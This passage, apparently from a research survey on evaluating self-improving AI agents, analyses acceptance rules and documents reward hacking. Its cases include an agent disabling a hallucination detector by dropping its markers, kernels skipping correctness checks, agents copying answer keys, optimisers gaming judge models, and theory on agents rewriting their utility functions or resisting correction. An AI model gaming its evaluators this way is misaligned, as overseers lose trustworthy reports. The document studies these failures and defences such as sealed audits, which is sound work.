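Worst-group scores are also noisier than the overall average. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50% in each of five groups, and each group has 20 tasks. The overall mean has a standard error of 5 points, while each group's score has a standard error of about 11. The lowest of the five scores will on average be about 13 points below the true rate, so the agent will seem to have a weak group when it has none. The result also depends on how the builders define the groups. A loss spread over several groups, or confined to part of a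 large one, may barely change any group's score.

Cai and colleagues offer a version that does not require defining groups in advance. Their original limit applies to the average change across all retained tasks, so with δ = 0.05, a group that makes up 5% of those tasks can lose all its performance while the average stays within the limit. They therefore suggest limiting the average change among the worst-affected retained tasks, such as the 5% with the largest changes. If this average is at most δ, every group that makes up at least 5% of the retained tasks changes by at most δ on average. Estimating this average as precisely as an ordinary mean may require about twenty times as many tasks.

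The strictest alternative is to reject any candidate that fails a task the incumbent solved. Chance alone makes this rule nearly unusable for agents whose results vary between runs. Suppose the incumbent has solved 60 tasks, and an equally good candidate solves each of them 95% of the time. If each task is run once, the candidate has about a 95% chance of failing at least one and being rejected. Repeated runs would help separate real losses from chance failures, but they multiply the number of runs every comparison needs. If the rule had applied to lost coverage, it would also have rejected all sixteen agents that *Beneath the Surface* examined.

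Some systems use milder safeguards against losing tasks. Cai and colleagues describe HarnessX as checking whether the agent now fails any tasks it had already solved. Self-Harness requires the score to rise on at least one of two task sets and fall on neither. This rule compares averages, so it can still miss lost tasks within each set.

Wang and colleagues tested a mild version on agents their searches had already produced. They formed sixteen pools, each with the initial agent and three later ones. Their rule accepted a candidate only if its mean score was higher than the incumbent's and its average loss across tasks was at most 0.05, counting tasks without a loss as zero. They applied the rule to two runs of each agent on 19 or 20 tasks. They then used a separate evaluation, with eight runs on other tasks, to identify the best agent in each pool.

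The stricter rule kept the best agent in 6 of the 16 pools, whereas the methods' original rules kept it in 15. The original rules have an advantage on this measure because three of the four accept almost anything that runs. But the count of six overstates the stricter rule's success, because in three of those pools the best agent was the initial one, which every pool keeps automatically. In the other 13 pools an evolved agent was best, and the stricter rule kept it in only three.

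Noise probably explains part of this. If two identical agents each solve a task half the time and each runs it twice, the second will appear to have lost 0.19 on average, because the rule counts its unlucky results and ignores its lucky ones. With six such tasks out of 20, an identical copy's loss will on average exceed the limit of 0.05. The requirement for a higher mean must also have caused some of the rejections, and the test does not separate the two.

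A system can also keep specialists, agents that do best on some tasks even if their overall average is lower. During its search, GEPA chooses which agent to modify from among those with the best score on at least one task, so a useful skill can survive in the archive after the top scorer has lost it. Keeping specialists makes the search slower to concentrate on strong agents, and an agent may be kept because of one lucky run. It also does not protect users from lost tasks if the builders release a single agent at the end. GEPA's final agents lost between two and nine covered tasks in the four settings.

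The alternative that takes the least compute is to keep the mean and list the fixed and broken tasks next to it. This requires no extra runs, and a person who knows the users could see at once that a change that gains 5 points also breaks seven tasks those users often need. But someone has to read the list before each change is adopted, which is hard to keep up when a search proposes dozens of them.

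## How an agent raises its score without doing the task

A list of fixed and broken tasks helps only if the tasks marked as fixed really are fixed. Evaluators make mistakes, and a search for higher scores tends to find modifications that benefit from those mistakes.

### How selection finds a flaw

Suppose one of the tests for a task passes if a certain file exists, regardless of its contents. Eventually, some modification makes the agent create that file, even if no human or model intends to cheat. The file might be a by-product of keeping better notes, for example. The score rises, so the acceptance rule keeps the modification, and every later version starts from code that includes it.

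A longer search is more likely to find a given flaw. If one modification in a hundred exploits it, a search that tries 80 modifications has a 55% chance of finding the exploit, and a search that tries 800 is almost certain to. Exploits also tend to outscore real improvements, because they can take a task to full marks at once, while real improvements are usually partial. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that a modified harness component stays in place for later versions, so such failures can build up from one cycle to the next.

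In the Self-Taught Optimizer, Zelikman and colleagues limited how often an improver could call the language model and the scoring function, but at first they did not strictly enforce the limits. Most of the early programs obeyed the limits, but those that ignored them scored better, so the improver picked those. The model also often left the limits out when it rewrote the improver, for "simplification".

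Their scoring function for the task of learning parity with noise also had a flaw. It compared an array of predictions with an array of correct labels, counted the matches and divided by the number of test examples. When a program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, the function reported an "accuracy" of over 1,000% instead of an error. This can happen, for example, if the predictions form a column and the labels a row, because the numerical library then compares every prediction with every label. With 50 examples that makes 2,500 comparisons, and if half of them match, the accuracy comes out as 1,250/50, or 2,500%, whereas a program that returns an array of the right shape can score at most 100%.

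### The Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment

The best-documented case comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that the model inside it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes faked its use of tools when its context became very long. It wrote out the tool call and an invented result as ordinary text. In one log, six tests of a database module appeared to pass in 0.001 seconds, followed by an explanation of why they had run so fast, but no test had run. Sakana AI explains that such a log then became part of the agent's own context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

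Zhang and colleagues asked the system to remove fake tool use. They kept most settings from the main experiment but gave each agent only three SWE-bench tasks, reasoning that an agent that fakes tool use on one task will probably do it on others. On each task, an agent earned one point if its log contained no fake tool use, and a second if it also used tools in all its calls to the model. Its score was the mean over the three tasks.

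The detector relied on special markers that the agent's code wrote into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's plain text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself and instructed it not to change the markers.

Agent 96 was one of two agents that stood out in a run of 150 iterations. It scored 1.67, which is the mean if, for example, two tasks score 2 points and one scores 1. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool calls, which made fake calls easier to spot. Later versions tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the text when no tool had run. This also removes what the detector looks for, but it does some good by keeping the false result from misleading the agent. Zhang and colleagues consider agent 96 a partial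 solution reached without gaming.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers and recorded each tool call in a different format, with a code comment about using a structured format instead of text markers. The underlying problem remained, but the detector could no longer catch it. A builder who released the top scorer would have released this agent rather than agent 96.

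The edit looks like routine tidying, so it is hard to tell whether the model meant to defeat the detector. Selection would have favoured the edit either way.

Zhang and colleagues report that gaming was more frequent when the agent could see the checking functions, though they give no rates. Hiding the functions did not stop agent 114, because the detector also relied on markers, and the agent could edit the part of its own code that wrote them.

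### Exploits in other systems

Sakana AI had already run into this problem with its AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips). The evaluator timed each kernel and checked its output for correctness. In February 2025, after outside analysts failed to reproduce the claimed speed-ups, the company admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). In a number of cases, the exploit let a kernel skip the correctness check.

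Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a related trick on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing such kernels. A kernel that does nothing is extremely fast, and it can pass if the evaluator reads the output from memory that still holds an earlier, correct result. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Sakana's follow-up, shows kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

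*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running prompt optimisers for contract review and code assessment. One optimiser worked on an agent that finds faulty clauses and explains the faults. A judging model compared each explanation with a human reviewer's and gave heavy weight to certain key terms. The optimiser added an instruction to the agent's prompt to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding faulty clauses.

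Another of Wahi's optimisers was supposed to bring a model's ratings of code, from 1 to 5, closer to reference ratings. It replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The model then produced no usable ratings, and a few lines of error handling in the scoring script, which nobody had thought of as part of the metric, silently filled in a 3 each time. Because the reference ratings were closer to 3 than the model's original ratings were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system adopted the change and kept it until a human reviewer caught it.

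In the third case the answer key was wrong. An error in importing the human labels had marked a contract as acceptable even though it lacked the required tax clauses, so the agent lost marks for correctly objecting to it. The optimiser responded by deleting the tax rules from the prompt. The agent's score went up, but it lost an ability it had before the search began.

A search over ordinary programs can also select one that scores well without doing the task. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build whole systems, such as a C compiler, while a search kept whichever version passed the most visible tests. One run produced both a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines and a table of 2,900 lines that stored the expected output for each visible test program. The compiler passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set. The search chose the table because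 it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the hidden ones. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a similar problem in harnesses, which can end up containing answers to the search tasks. In the extreme case, a harness scores 100 on the search tasks, but the stored answers don't help it on any others.

When a language model proposes the changes to a self-evolving system, it can find flaws in the scoring without relying on luck. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use the evolutionary coding system AlphaEvolve, quotes a user whose run produced code that defined a new type of list and changed what its length meant. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel. The model's code instead searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already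 computed, and returned that.

### What each kind of evaluator gets wrong

Passing a test suite doesn't show that a program handles cases the suite leaves out. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed every test in an established suite of over 900 programs. On *SpecBench* it passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The established suite had checked only that valid programs ran correctly.

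Tests can also miss how parts work together. One agent wrote a database that handled joining, grouping and filtering separately and passed every visible test. It passed only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined these operations in a single query.

Tests can fail correct answers too, and this encourages gaming. *EvilGenie* (2025) examined programming problems in which some test cases contradict the problem statement or accept only one arbitrary answer out of several valid ones. Agents gamed these problems far more often than the others. An honest solution fails such a test, so writing the expected output into the code may be the only way to pass.

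Checking programs, which compute a number such as accuracy or speed, tend to go wrong on inputs and outputs their programmers did not expect, such as the array of the wrong shape and the default rating of 3. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that KernelBench's random inputs cannot reveal some wrong answers. One task asks for the mean of a softmax, a function that turns *n* numbers into positive shares adding up to 1. The mean is always 1/*n*, so a kernel can ignore its input and still be right. Another task subtracts 2 from each input and replaces negative results with 0, so the answer is always 0 if the inputs lie between 0 and 1.

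Rigid formulas reject good work as well. Wahi's script accepted a quoted contract passage only if

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \ge 0.5$$

where *A* is the set of words the agent quoted and *B* the set in the reference passage. If the reference has 40 different words and the agent quotes only the 15 that matter, the ratio is 15/40, or 0.375, and the answer fails. Selection on this score favours agents that quote at length.

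Judging models can assess qualities that no test covers, such as whether an explanation makes sense, but they typically err by rewarding work that only looks competent. One of Wahi's judges rated a service 4 out of 5 for robustness, though it kept allocating memory without releasing it. A human expert rated it 1. The judge also gave a 4 to a library that silently discarded every error, and praised this behaviour as defensive. It had found the relevant code but misjudged it, so telling it to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

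Four successive rewrites of the judge's rubric did not improve its exact agreement with the reference ratings, which started at 46.3% and stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. The evidence for this remedy is weak, because the gain over the original rubric was three repositories out of 54 and another model had supplied most of the reference ratings.

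Judges are also prone to extremal Goodhart because selection moves a system's output away from the data used to build a fixed evaluator, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes.

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges give undeserved credit on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks where the state of a database shows whether the agent succeeded. A small judging model passed 17.3% of failed attempts with a general-purpose rubric and 11.5% with a rubric optimised against known outcomes. The second rate is about a third lower than the first, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half, and the difference comes from three attempts out of about 52. Overall agreement with the true outcomes did not differ significantly between the two rubrics.

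They argue that false passes matter more than false fails, because a false pass puts a broken agent into use and a false fail only costs a retry. For selection, it also matters whether the rate varies between candidates. Let *p* be an agent's true success rate, *f* the share of its failures that the judge passes, and *g* the share of its successes that the judge fails. The measured score is then

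$$m = p(1-g) + (1-p)f$$

A judge passes a fraction *f* of failed tasks and rejects a fraction *g* of solved ones. If *f* and *g* are the same for every candidate and add up to less than 1, the judge shrinks the differences between candidates but ranks them correctly. The ranking can be wrong if *f* varies between candidates. For example, if *g* is 0, an incumbent that solves 50% of its tasks with *f* at 17% gets a measured score of 58.5%. A candidate that solves only 45% but writes more confident reports might raise *f* to 40% and score 67%. An average error rate from a one-off study of the judge cannot rule this out.

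### How often agents exploit a flaw

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. Frontier models that saw only the task description could exploit the checks on 323 of them, or 16%. This measures how many tasks are open to gaming, not how often agents game them.

An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, tested whether a search exploits such openings. Three models from late 2025 each tried to improve code over 100 steps while they saw only a public score that took little compute. For 43 GPU kernels, the public score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model with that kernel. For ten algorithm problems, the private score used a larger set of test cases. In 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the algorithm runs, the public score improved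 and the private score did not.

Zhao and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" broadly, to cover all of these cases. A kernel can be truly faster on its own without speeding up training, perhaps because other steps take most of the time. The figures therefore include overfitting and choosing the wrong thing to measure, as well as gaming the evaluator. When they sorted the failures in *SpecBench* by type, they found few deliberate exploits and many more failures to make separate features work together.

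On the kernel tasks, the share with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100. The agent probably found the easy real improvements first, and after that much of what raised the score no longer helped with training.

Exploit rates also depend heavily on the model and the set-up. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, argues against pooling them into a single figure. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a version trained further by reinforcement learning, 13.9%. A useful report of an exploit rate has to state what counts as an exploit, whether the agent could see the tests, and whether the behaviour persists once the flaw is fixed.

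### Hiding the checks

Hiding the scoring code from the agent makes it harder for the agent to exploit a flaw deliberately. But selection still depends on the score, so an exploit that arises by accident still survives. A check that is not used for selection can reveal the exploit, as the hidden tests did with the lookup table, but only after the search has used its budget on it.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence. Their system, AIDE², searches for better versions of a machine-learning research agent by rewriting its code. The agent sees only a public score while it works on a task, but AIDE² selects which versions to keep by a private score on data the agent never sees. Srikanth and colleagues tested three versions on 38 combinations of a GPU kernel and a training program, none of which the search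 had used. The initial agent had a public gain that did not carry over in 55% of the combinations. That share fell to 39% for a version from the middle of the run and 32% for the final one. The share was 39% for a research agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

So self-improvement does not always make gaming worse. The final agent's prompts remind the model that it cannot see the private data and should prefer general solutions, which may have reduced gaming. But Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which changes caused the decline, and they did not run a comparison in which the search selected agents by their public score. The result also comes from a single lineage of agents.

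The final agent also repaired a faulty evaluation. On one task, a single failed test case had crashed the scoring of all the others, and the agent added a small patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues remark that the system repaired the evaluation rather than exploiting it, but the repair also raised the agent's score. An acceptance rule cannot distinguish a repair from an exploit if both raise the score, so this case provides little evidence about what selection would do when acting honestly would lower the score.

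Hidden checks work only if the agent cannot reach any part of them. In some of Wahi's early runs, agents could open a folder of old results that included the expected answers. They copied the answers, and one agent wrote in its recorded reasoning, "We will output this exact string." The agents passed all 47 cases in a contract benchmark. With the same prompt in a clean workspace without tools, the pass rate was 68.1%.

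*Evo-Bench* separates the agent from the scoring more strictly. The model that rewrites the harness may see the expected answers, because it has to diagnose failures, but it can't edit any of the scoring code. The agent that attempts the tasks gets a fresh workspace without answers or scoring code. This setup would have blocked agent 114's edit to the markers. Even so, an audit found affected trials for one of the models tested, and the researchers set those scores to zero.

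A mistake in one of Wahi's 47 cases exposed the copied answers. The case required agents to report a full stop in a standard opening sentence as a fatal violation. An agent could not reach that answer by reading the contract honestly, so any agent that passed must have seen the answer key. Wahi now plants such impossible cases and treats a perfect score as a sign of a leak. They take little effort to add and can reveal leaks that nobody has thought of. They do not detect an agent that gains points from the judge by using key terms, and an agent that recognised an impossible case could fail it deliberately.

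The opposite approach, showing the agent more tests, has had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap between visible and hidden test results shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. More tests seem to help when the agent could do the work but had no reason to, and to help little when the work is too hard for it.

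Builders can also look for flaws in the checks before the search starts. Zhong and colleagues had one model try to pass the checks without doing the task while another fixed the flaws it exploited, and repeated this over several rounds. This lowered the success rate of attacks to 0% on KernelBench and from 39% to 17% on Terminal-Bench. A long search could still exploit the remaining flaws, because it gets many more attempts than the attacking model had.

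### Using several evaluators

A second evaluator protects against an exploit only if the exploit does not fool it too. Suppose one modification in a hundred fools the first evaluator, and one in a hundred of those also fools the second. A search that tries 80 modifications then has less than a 1% chance of finding one that fools both. If every modification that fools the first evaluator also fools the second, the chance is 55%. Two judging models from the same family probably both give higher scores to fluent, confident writing, so they offer less protection than a judge combined with a test suite.

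Whether an exploit succeeds also depends on how the builders combine the evaluators' scores. An exploit that earns 1.0 from a fooled evaluator and 0.4 from a sound one averages 0.7, which beats an honest agent with 0.6 from each. If the acceptance rule uses the lower of the two scores, the honest agent wins by 0.6 to 0.4. However, a mistakenly low score from either evaluator can then cause a good candidate to be rejected.

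Comparing scores across benchmarks can at least raise suspicion of an exploit. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a training run at the AI company Poolside in which the model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose about 20 points over a weekend, to roughly 64%. No other benchmark showed a similar jump. The team found that the model could exploit the project's version history, which was still in the task files, and closed the leak. A smaller gain, or an exploit that worked on several benchmarks at once, might have gone unnoticed.

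Different evaluators catch different exploits. *EvilGenie* compared three ways to detect gaming: held-out tests, judging models and a check for edited test files. A judging model was very effective in clear cases, and held-out tests added little to it. In *SpecBench*, however, held-out tests exposed the lookup table, which failed all of them. Held-out tests work well against exploits that depend on the visible answers, but poorly when a solution gives correct outputs by a forbidden method.

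### Reading transcripts and code changes

Sakana AI found the missing markers because the Darwin Gödel Machine records every change in an agent's ancestry, but someone still had to recognise that an apparently harmless format change had disabled the detector.

Transcripts can show reward hacking more explicitly than code does, but they don't always reveal it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a study by Thaman in which the model's reasoning contained an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes. Zhao and colleagues mention a test in which GPT-5.2, since superseded, detected only 63% of the exploits in a collection of transcripts. If a system discards agents whose transcripts look suspicious, it favours agents that exploit flaws without mentioning them, and the transcripts become less useful as evidence.

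Having a model review each proposed change takes little compute. In Wahi's largest run, diagnosing failures and writing and reviewing changes took about 15,000 tokens, while running the evaluation took about 45 million. But a reviewer cannot tell from the text how a change will behave. Across about fifty iterations, Wahi's reviewing model approved six changes that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. AlphaEvolve users also had a model check their experiments for known loopholes before a run. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that this model caught common loopholes, but exploits still often emerged later.

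Zhao and colleagues also had the searching model review its own history and judge whether it was exploiting the benchmark. The table shows how often the public score improved but the private score did not.

| When the model reviewed its search | GPU kernels | Algorithm problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
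| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after every new best score helped on the kernels but made things worse on the algorithm problems. There is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should work when 10% and 20% do not, so chance may explain part of the improvement. The model received a warning after a review if it seemed to be exploiting a flaw, but the search still chose versions by the same public score.

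## When the agent writes or changes its own evaluator

In the exploits described so far, the builders supplied the evaluator. Some systems let the agent write the tests used to judge its work, usually because nobody else can. A bug report in an established project comes with a test suite, but a request to play a game well or write a useful market report does not. The agent often learns what such a task involves only by trying it, so a person writing the tests would have to revise them after every round.

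Letting the agent write the tests saves that labour, but gives it a second way to raise its score. Suppose an agent's program passes 6 of the 10 tests the agent wrote. The agent can improve the program, which may take many attempts, or replace the 4 failing tests with ones the program already passes, which takes a single edit. The score can also be inflated without any intention to cheat. An agent that misunderstands a task will probably write a program and tests that share the misunderstanding, so the program will pass even though it is wrong.

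### Agents that can change their own utility function

Theorists studied an extreme version of this problem before anyone built agents from language models. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for winning. The agent discovers that the interface also accepts a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Every position then counts as a perfect result, so the agent has no reason to play well.

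Whether an agent would use the command depends on how it values the future. Let $u_t$ be its utility function at time *t*, with values between 0 and 1, and let $h_k$ be the record of everything it has done and observed up to step *k*. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. Everitt and colleagues compare two ways to value an action:

$$Q^{\text{he}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big], \qquad Q^{\text{re}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

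A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, switching to a constant utility of 1 gives it a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible, whatever happens on the board.

The second belongs to a "realistic" agent, which scores the whole future with its current utility function and correctly predicts how a modification would change its behaviour. It would reject the command, because its later self would stop trying to win. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. They also describe an "ignorant" agent, which uses its current utility function but assumes that a modification will not affect its later choices. It therefore rates harmful modifications no worse than harmless ones,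 and may damage itself by accident.

The realistic agent's stability is a drawback if the designers got the first utility function wrong, because the agent will resist their corrections. The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with the evidence. For example, the chess agent could keep its utility function but alter the chess program to report wins.

Finally, the theorem assumes perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the result fails for agents that sometimes choose a worse action or have an inaccurate model of their environment. Self-modification can then make performance fall exponentially, and an initially aligned agent can gradually drift away from human values.

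The acceptance rules of self-evolving agents involve a similar choice, although the agents do not calculate these sums. A system that uses a candidate's new tests to decide whether to adopt it resembles the hedonistic agent, while one that uses the incumbent's tests resembles the realistic agent and keeps any mistakes in the first tests.

### Ten rounds of editing a program and its tests

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that play Atari games. Each run began with a weak program and a first set of tests. In each of ten rounds, the model read the code and the test results, then submitted a new program and new tests. The tests produced a self-score between 0 and 1. The researchers separately measured deployment value, which was the average score over 30 complete games that the agent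 never saw. These games ran under altered conditions, such as a console that sometimes repeats the previous action.

Without any safeguard, the self-score ended at 0.70 or above in all 35 combinations of seven models and five games, yet 15 of the final programs scored below random play. Six of the 15 were Pong programs that lost every point, though random play does only 0.3 points better in that game. The difference was larger in other games. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest scored 0, against 68 for random play, but its self-score was 1.00. Qwen3.6-Plus's programs scored below random play in all five games, with self-scores of at least 0.92.

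Some of the agents never found a useful strategy, and their tests could not help them find one because the programs already passed. Others found a good strategy and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the game score reached 17.6, dropped to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the program kept passing nearly all of the agent's tests.

The altered conditions, rather than who wrote the tests, may explain part of the gap. A human who did not know that the console would repeat actions might also have written tests that failed to account for it, and the main experiments include no comparison with tests written by such a person. They do show that a high self-score was a weak predictor of how well a program would play.

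Guo and colleagues also tried two restrictions on the tests. One allowed only edits that made the tests stricter, and the other required each candidate to beat a trivial baseline. On Breakout, with each restriction, four of six models had a lower average game score than with no protection. An agent can make its tests stricter and still test the wrong situations, and a program can beat a trivial baseline after losing much of what the incumbent could do.

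### When the agent's own evidence is not enough

Any acceptance rule that relies only on evidence the agent can see faces a limit. Let $P_+$ be the probability distribution of that evidence when the candidate is at least as good as the incumbent, and $P_-$ the distribution when it is worse. If α is the chance of rejecting a good candidate and β the chance of accepting a worse one, then

$$\alpha + \beta \;\ge\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)$$

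TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions. It is 0 if the evidence has the same distribution for good and bad candidates, and 1 if the two kinds of evidence never overlap. The rule must make more mistakes as TV gets smaller.

Acceptance is an event with probability 1 − α for good candidates and β for bad ones, so the difference between these probabilities, 1 − α − β, cannot exceed TV. Rearranging gives the limit.

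Suppose good candidates pass their own tests 95% of the time and bad ones 90% of the time, and the acceptance rule uses only whether a candidate passed. The total variation distance (TV) between good and bad candidates' results is then 0.05, so the rule's two error rates add up to at least 95%. A rule that accepts every candidate that passes wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones and wrongly accepts 90% of the bad ones. A rule that rejects every candidate avoids accepting bad ones but rejects all the good ones.

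Self-written tests can still be useful despite this limit. If bad candidates passed only 10% of the time, the two error rates could add up to as little as 15%. The same inequality applies to outside evidence, so an external check helps only if it adds information that separates good candidates from bad ones.

Asking the same judging model many times may add little accuracy. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves that a majority vote over *N* independent checks is wrong with probability at most $e^{-N/18}$ if each check is right at least two times in three. With 101 checks, that is below 0.4%. But calls to the same model tend to share errors, so they are not independent. And if the model accepts a particular wrong answer two times in three, more votes make the majority more likely to accept it.

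### A sealed audit

Guo and colleagues propose SEAL, a remedy in which the agent keeps its tests but the system no longer uses them to decide what to adopt. One round works as follows.

1. The agent submits a new program with new tests, and the system rejects the submission if it fails basic validity checks.
2. The system runs the agent's tests and records the self-score, which plays no part in the decision.
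3. The system runs the incumbent and the candidate on a fixed set of hidden games. These differ from the games used for training, for the agent's tests and for the final measurement. Call the incumbent's audit score *b* and the candidate's *c*.
4. The candidate passes if $c \ge b - \delta$, where the slack δ is the larger of a fixed minimum and a set fraction of *b*.
5. If the candidate passes, its program and tests replace the old ones. Otherwise the system keeps both the old program and the old tests.
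6. The agent learns only whether the system accepted or rejected its submission.

Because the audit comes from outside, the agent cannot choose easy games for it. Hiding the games and scores makes it harder for the agent to overfit to the audit over many rounds, the usual danger of reusing a validation set. The slack prevents small random differences from blocking useful changes, but it also permits a slow decline. With a slack of 5%, ten successive candidates that each score 5% below the previous one would all pass, leaving the agent at about 60% of its original score.

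Other developers also separate proposing changes from grading them. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a self-improving system that keeps a sealed evaluator and held-out tasks outside the part that changes. Google's *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* requires that whatever proposes a fix never grades it.

The table gives the final Breakout scores, averaged over three runs. Random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5.

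| Model | No protection | Only stricter tests | Must beat trivial baseline | Self-test gate with rollback | Sealed audit | Audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
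| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

The sealed audit had the highest average for every model, tying once with the version that revealed audit scores. Results varied widely between runs. Doubao's three runs with the sealed audit spanned 52 points, so its drop from 35.1 to 12.7 is weak evidence that revealing the scores does harm.

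In three other games, the sealed audit did better than no protection in nine of twelve comparisons, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. The programs still played badly by human standards. In Ms. Pac-Man, the best average score was 1,713, compared with a human reference score of 6,952.

Some methods got more candidates than others in these comparisons, so some of the gain could have come from extra search. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller Breakout test in which every method got the same number of candidates.

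| Model | No protection | Self-test gate with rollback | Sealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

The middle method checks candidates using only the agent's own tests, and it restores the last accepted program and tests when a candidate fails. Its final score was 6.2 points higher than with no protection, while the sealed audit's was 7.7 points higher, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from rollback. The best programs found were of similar quality under all three methods, with average peak scores of 14.6 for no protection, 14.4 for the middle method and 15.8 for the sealed audit. By the end, agents without protection had fallen an average of 6.9 points from their peak, compared with about half a point under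 the other two methods.

With only four models, the sealed audit's remaining 1.5-point advantage could be due to chance. This result weakens Guo and colleagues' conclusion that reliable self-improvement needs a signal from outside the agent. However, the self-test gate was inconsistent. With GPT-5.5, it reached 19.9 here but only 7.2 in the larger experiment, slightly below the result with no protection.

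The sealed audit is itself a proxy and can give the worse program a higher score. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the second program to pass the audit raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, while deployment value fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The audit then rejected all 19 later candidates, which prevented further losses but left the worse program in place.

### Evaluators that evolve against fixed data

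An audit can use the score from an Atari game, but no program can reliably score a scientific paper. A model can judge the papers instead, but only until the agents learn to satisfy it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports a search in which a fixed AI reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of the writing agent's validation papers, whereas human reviewers had accepted only half of the papers in the reference data. Once every paper is accepted, the score can no longer distinguish a better writing agent from a worse one.

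The Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore lets the evaluator improve during the search. Each version in its archive contains several roles, such as a writer and a reviewer, and a "meta-agent" that edits the code for all of them. The utility of a version *a* is

$$U(a) = \frac{\bar p_1(a) + \bar p_2(a) + \dots + \bar p_K(a)}{K}$$

*K* is the number of roles, and $\bar p_r(a)$ is the version's success rate in role *r*, averaged over that role's tasks. Every role therefore counts equally, however many tasks it has. If the coder solves 70% of its tasks and the reviewer judges 60% of its patches correctly, the utility is 65%. Five points gained in reviewing would offset five points lost in coding, so the researchers report the best version for a single role as well as the best overall.

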